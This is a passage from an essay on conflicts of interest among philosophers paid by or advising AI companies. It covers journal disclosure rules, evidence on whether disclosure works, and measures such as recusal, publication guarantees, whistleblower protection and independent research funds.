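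The rule would add little to what readers know about company philosophers, whose employer usually appears under their names. It would reveal more about a professor who advises a company on the side, or who could write a paper only because a company gave them access to an unreleased model. However, the letter's examples do not include a company's right to approve a paper before publication. One commenter on Daily Nous asked how journals should treat researchers who have signed non-disclosure agreements, and nobody answered. Journals could ask authors whether anyone else had the power to change or block the text.

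The letter had more than 150 signatories when Victor Kumar responded to it in the week of its release, and around 170 when O'Connor and Callender explained it on Daily Nous. An editor at the Journal of Philosophy gave a friendly reply there, saying the journal would consider the letter before reopening submissions the following month, but did not announce a policy.

Some journals already had broad conflict-of-interest rules. Philosophy of Science, whose rules appear in Cambridge University Press' *Publishing ethics*, requires authors to declare every grant from the past 36 months whose source restricted how they could use the money, even if it did not pay for the paper. The journal publishes this information with the article. It also asks authors to declare unrestricted money and other relationships that might seem relevant, and advises them to include anything they are unsure about. Philosophy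 and the Mind Sciences' *Publication Ethics* similarly covers anything that people might perceive as undermining an objective decision. The letter therefore asks most journals to do what a few have already found workable.

Science journals were once equally lax. In an article for the American Association of University Professors, Sheldon Krimsky cites a study he published with L. S. Rothenberg in 2001, which found that only 16% of general science and medical journals had disclosure policies. Letters helped to change that. CSPI's *Scientists call on journals to disclose authors' conflicts of interest* describes a letter from more than two dozen prominent scientists to Science, the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences and 200 other journals. Brickley's *Journals 'Fess Up to Authors' Financial Conflicts* reports that Nature and Science tightened their rules after critics wrote letters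 exposing authors with a financial stake in their subjects.

### How much to declare, and what comes next

Few critics of the letter object to disclosure itself. Patrick Lin, a technology ethicist with industry ties, signed it but worried about the burden and about where to draw the line, such as whether a philosopher must declare a conference flight paid for by an AI company. He said academics don't normally count paid travel as a conflict, and that he probably couldn't work out who had sponsored all his own conference trips in the past twenty years. O'Connor thought travel gifts clearly belong in a disclosure. Callender added that drug companies used to send doctors on trips to places like Paris and the Bahamas, and that lavish AI ethics conferences in Hawaii, open only to opponents of regulation, would look much the same.

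Even a meal worth less than $20 affects which company's drugs a doctor prescribes, according to research quoted in Ciurria (2025). Researchers could discover this only because a US law, the Sunshine Act, created a public record of payments to doctors. Disclosure can therefore be useful even if readers of individual articles ignore it, because it lets researchers study the whole field later.

J. P. Loo suggested that philosophers could reduce the burden by keeping a public register of their interests and referring readers to it. They would then not have to decide with each paper whether an old trip had become relevant. Lin was still wary, because governments or hostile members of the public might use such a record against the people listed in it. He would start with disclosures that the law already requires or that academics already accept.

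Lin also asked why journals should require authors to declare industry ties but not their religion or politics, which can bias them too. O'Connor answered that industry systematically gets involved in research to protect dangerous products. Lin replied that churches and political parties sometimes do that as well, and that the journal Science already asks about relevant personal beliefs. O'Connor's answer is a better reason to start with industry ties than to require only those. But a journal can ask about a grant without prying into anyone's conscience, and that may be reason enough to treat money differently.

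Kumar accepts the main proposal in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* but objects to three details. He thinks asking about close personal relationships is too broad, that asking for retroactive disclosures applies a rule to people who had no chance to follow it, and that journals should correct a paper with a missing disclosure rather than retract it. He seems right about retraction, since an argument does not become worse when readers learn who paid for it. His case against retroactive disclosure is weaker, because a journal could invite authors to add a note to old papers without accusing them of anything.

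Kumar worries more that some signatories will next want journals to ban industry-funded work, or that colleagues will use the disclosures to shun people. O'Connor and Callender compare AI companies to tobacco companies, which suggests that disclosure alone would not be enough. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, would also be happy to disclose the work, but he said a rule against reviewing papers with industry ties would be "something else entirely".

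Callender told Greco that the letter's authors want "transparency, not disassociation", though he personally favours disassociation in special cases such as tobacco. He also described measures in between, such as the University of California's policy of letting its researchers take tobacco money subject to a special review. Kumar then asked why Callender would not also favour disassociation from big AI if it is as harmful as big tobacco. Nobody replied to Kumar in the thread.

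The worry has some basis. In the *Open Letter* from Fossil Free Research, academics ask British and American universities to ban research funding from fossil fuel companies. But that campaign did not need a disclosure rule to start, and philosophers who want a ban on AI money could campaign for one whatever the journals decide. Without disclosure, people debating a ban would have to guess how much money is involved.

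### Whether disclosure works

Readers learn from a disclosure that a bias may exist, but not how large it is or in which direction to correct for it. Elliott noted that they can't even tell whether an author received a hundred dollars or hundreds of thousands.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which students guessed the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it briefly from a distance. Each got advice from another student who had seen the jar close up. Advisers who were paid more if the guess was accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers who were paid more if the guess was high suggested an average of $20.16 when the guesser did not know about this incentive, and $24.16 when the guesser did.

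Disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration, from $3.68 to $7.68. The guessers trusted the disclosed advice less and discounted it, but not by enough to offset the added exaggeration. They made larger errors and earned less than guessers who did not know about the conflict, while their advisers earned more. The advisers may have exaggerated more to make up for the distrust they expected, or because they felt free to do so once the guessers had been warned.

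In 2013 Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people sometimes followed advice more often when the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, even though they trusted the advice less, because they did not want to seem to be accusing the adviser. This pressure was weaker when they could decide in private or when a third party told them about the conflict. In 2014 Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. In 2019 Sah found that disclosure made advice less biased when advisers were reminded of their duty to put the client first.

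On the whole, these results favour disclosure in journals, where readers make up their minds in private and an editor prints the notice. A philosopher who expects to declare a consultancy may also decline it. Exaggerating is harder in a philosophy paper than when suggesting a number to a stranger, because referees will object. The original warning is more relevant to a philosopher who advises managers in person and mentions owning shares.

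Readers may also ignore disclosures. In a trial published in the BMJ in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues showed the authors' declared conflicts to some reviewers at an emergency medicine journal but not to others. Across about 3,000 reviews, the disclosures had no detectable effect on the papers' ratings. Yet in an earlier experiment, doctors rated identical studies as less rigorous when they carried an industry label. A prominent label seems to affect readers more than a form that comes with the manuscript.

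Disclosure rules also depend on authors following them. In the social media research that Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined, many papers did not disclose industry ties that the journals' rules covered. A philosophy journal that adopted similar rules without checking compliance might have the same problem.

### Changing the terms of the job

A company can try to remove a conflict that a declaration leaves in place. The simplest method is recusal, in which the person with the conflict takes no part in the decision. Cambridge University Press expects reviewers with a serious competing interest to withdraw, and journals can usually find a replacement. A frontier developer can't find one as easily, because if a philosopher owns shares in the company, nearly everyone who might replace them does too.

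Recusal works better against people's pride in their own work. After Enron, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A developer could similarly stop the philosophers who write a model's constitution from judging how well it has turned out. This would cost almost nothing, but it would do little about the influence of money.

Paying a philosopher in cash instead of shares reduces the financial conflict of interest more directly. In the earlier example, a philosopher with $3 million in shares lost $600,000 when the company halted a release. A philosopher with the same amount in cash would lose nothing. But if $1 million of the cash were due in later instalments that ended on dismissal, and objecting to a release carried a 20% chance of dismissal, objecting would still have an expected cost of $200,000. The company could solve this by promising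 to pay dismissed philosophers the full amount unless it proved misconduct. It would then sometimes pay a large sum to a philosopher who was bad at the job, but that is probably acceptable in return for honest advice on dangerous products.

A fixed term of, say, five years would protect critics from dismissal, just as it would have protected the members of Elliott's commercial review boards. But a company can keep paying people and stop inviting them to meetings, so the contract would also have to give the philosopher a right to data, computing power and a hearing before each release.

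Universities could provide some job security by granting longer leave. Leave from a university post often lasts only a year or two. If it lasted five, more philosophers could resign from an AI company on principle and still have a post to return to. Departments would find this inconvenient, and the philosophers would have divided loyalties for longer.

### Rights to publish and to warn

A company philosopher with a secure job may still need permission to publish. A contract could let the company delay a paper for sixty days to remove trade secrets and private data, and reply to the paper, but not block publication. Joe Carlsmith has more freedom than this on most subjects but less on his own work at Anthropic, where a guarantee would matter most.

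Such a guarantee would not reveal studies that researchers abandon before writing them up. In medicine, requiring researchers to register trials in advance reduced that problem. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart trials funded by one American government institute. Before 2000, when registration became normal, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit from the treatment, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other practices changed in the same period, but researchers could no longer quietly replace their planned outcome with one that looked better.

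If an AI company registered its studies of a model's behaviour, outsiders could count the ones it did not publish. In the earlier example of a company that finished twenty studies and published fourteen, they would at least know that six were missing. Registration would be pointless for a conceptual paper on fairness, because there is no result to conceal until the philosopher has written the argument.

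Whistleblower law protects people who disclose something their company wanted to keep secret. A 2025 California law bars large frontier AI developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and requires the developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. It covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

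A philosopher who tests models for dangerous behaviour would probably qualify for protection, but one who writes about flattery might not. This part of the law also would not cover a report that a model had only made lonely people more dependent. Widening the law to include every ethical disagreement would be a mistake, since companies need to keep some secrets and employees are often wrong. But legislators could protect staff who reveal that a company has lied to the public about its ethical work, because whether it lied is a question of fact that a court can settle.

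### Money and access at arm's length

None of these measures would prevent industrial selection, in which a company funds people who already agree with it. Preventing that requires someone outside the company to choose whom to fund. Jon Hendrix, a consultant who advised hospitals on ethics, had a small version of such an arrangement. *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves* reports him as saying that he charged a flat rate, paid from a hospital foundation's money, and so felt able to disagree with the hospitals.

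Several AI companies could pay into a common fund by a fixed formula and have no say in its grants. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has worked roughly like this since 1980, with the US government and carmakers each paying about half of its core costs. In 2000 it published a reanalysis, partly funded by carmakers, of a study linking fine particles to early death. Industry groups had disputed the study, but the reanalysis confirmed the link.

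Pooling money isn't enough. The tobacco companies also had a joint research fund and used it to spread doubt. The carmakers' money was safer because they didn't control the institute. AI companies have made a start with the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced with several philanthropists in 2023. An outside nonprofit administered it at first, but when the nonprofit closed, the companies' own association took over.

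A levy of 0.1% on a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $10 million a year. At $200,000 each, that would pay for fifty researchers, more than three times the number of philosophers WIRED counted at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. The fund's committee might have biases, as Kumar says charitable foundations do. It could limit these biases by rejecting weak applications and choosing among the rest by lottery. In the example of philosophers who write about AI companions, funding people regardless of their views left the balance of papers unchanged.

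Even a large, well-paid group of outside researchers would need access to the AI companies they study. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model. It requires the largest online platforms to give data to researchers approved by a national regulator for research on certain risks to society. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. The platform can object on grounds such as security, but the regulator decides.

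A similar law for frontier developers would need stricter precautions, because someone who stole a powerful model could do far more damage than someone who leaked a sample of posts. But most ethicists could do their work on the company's own computers, without a copy of the model. They need to question the model before release and to read conversations after the company has removed users' names.
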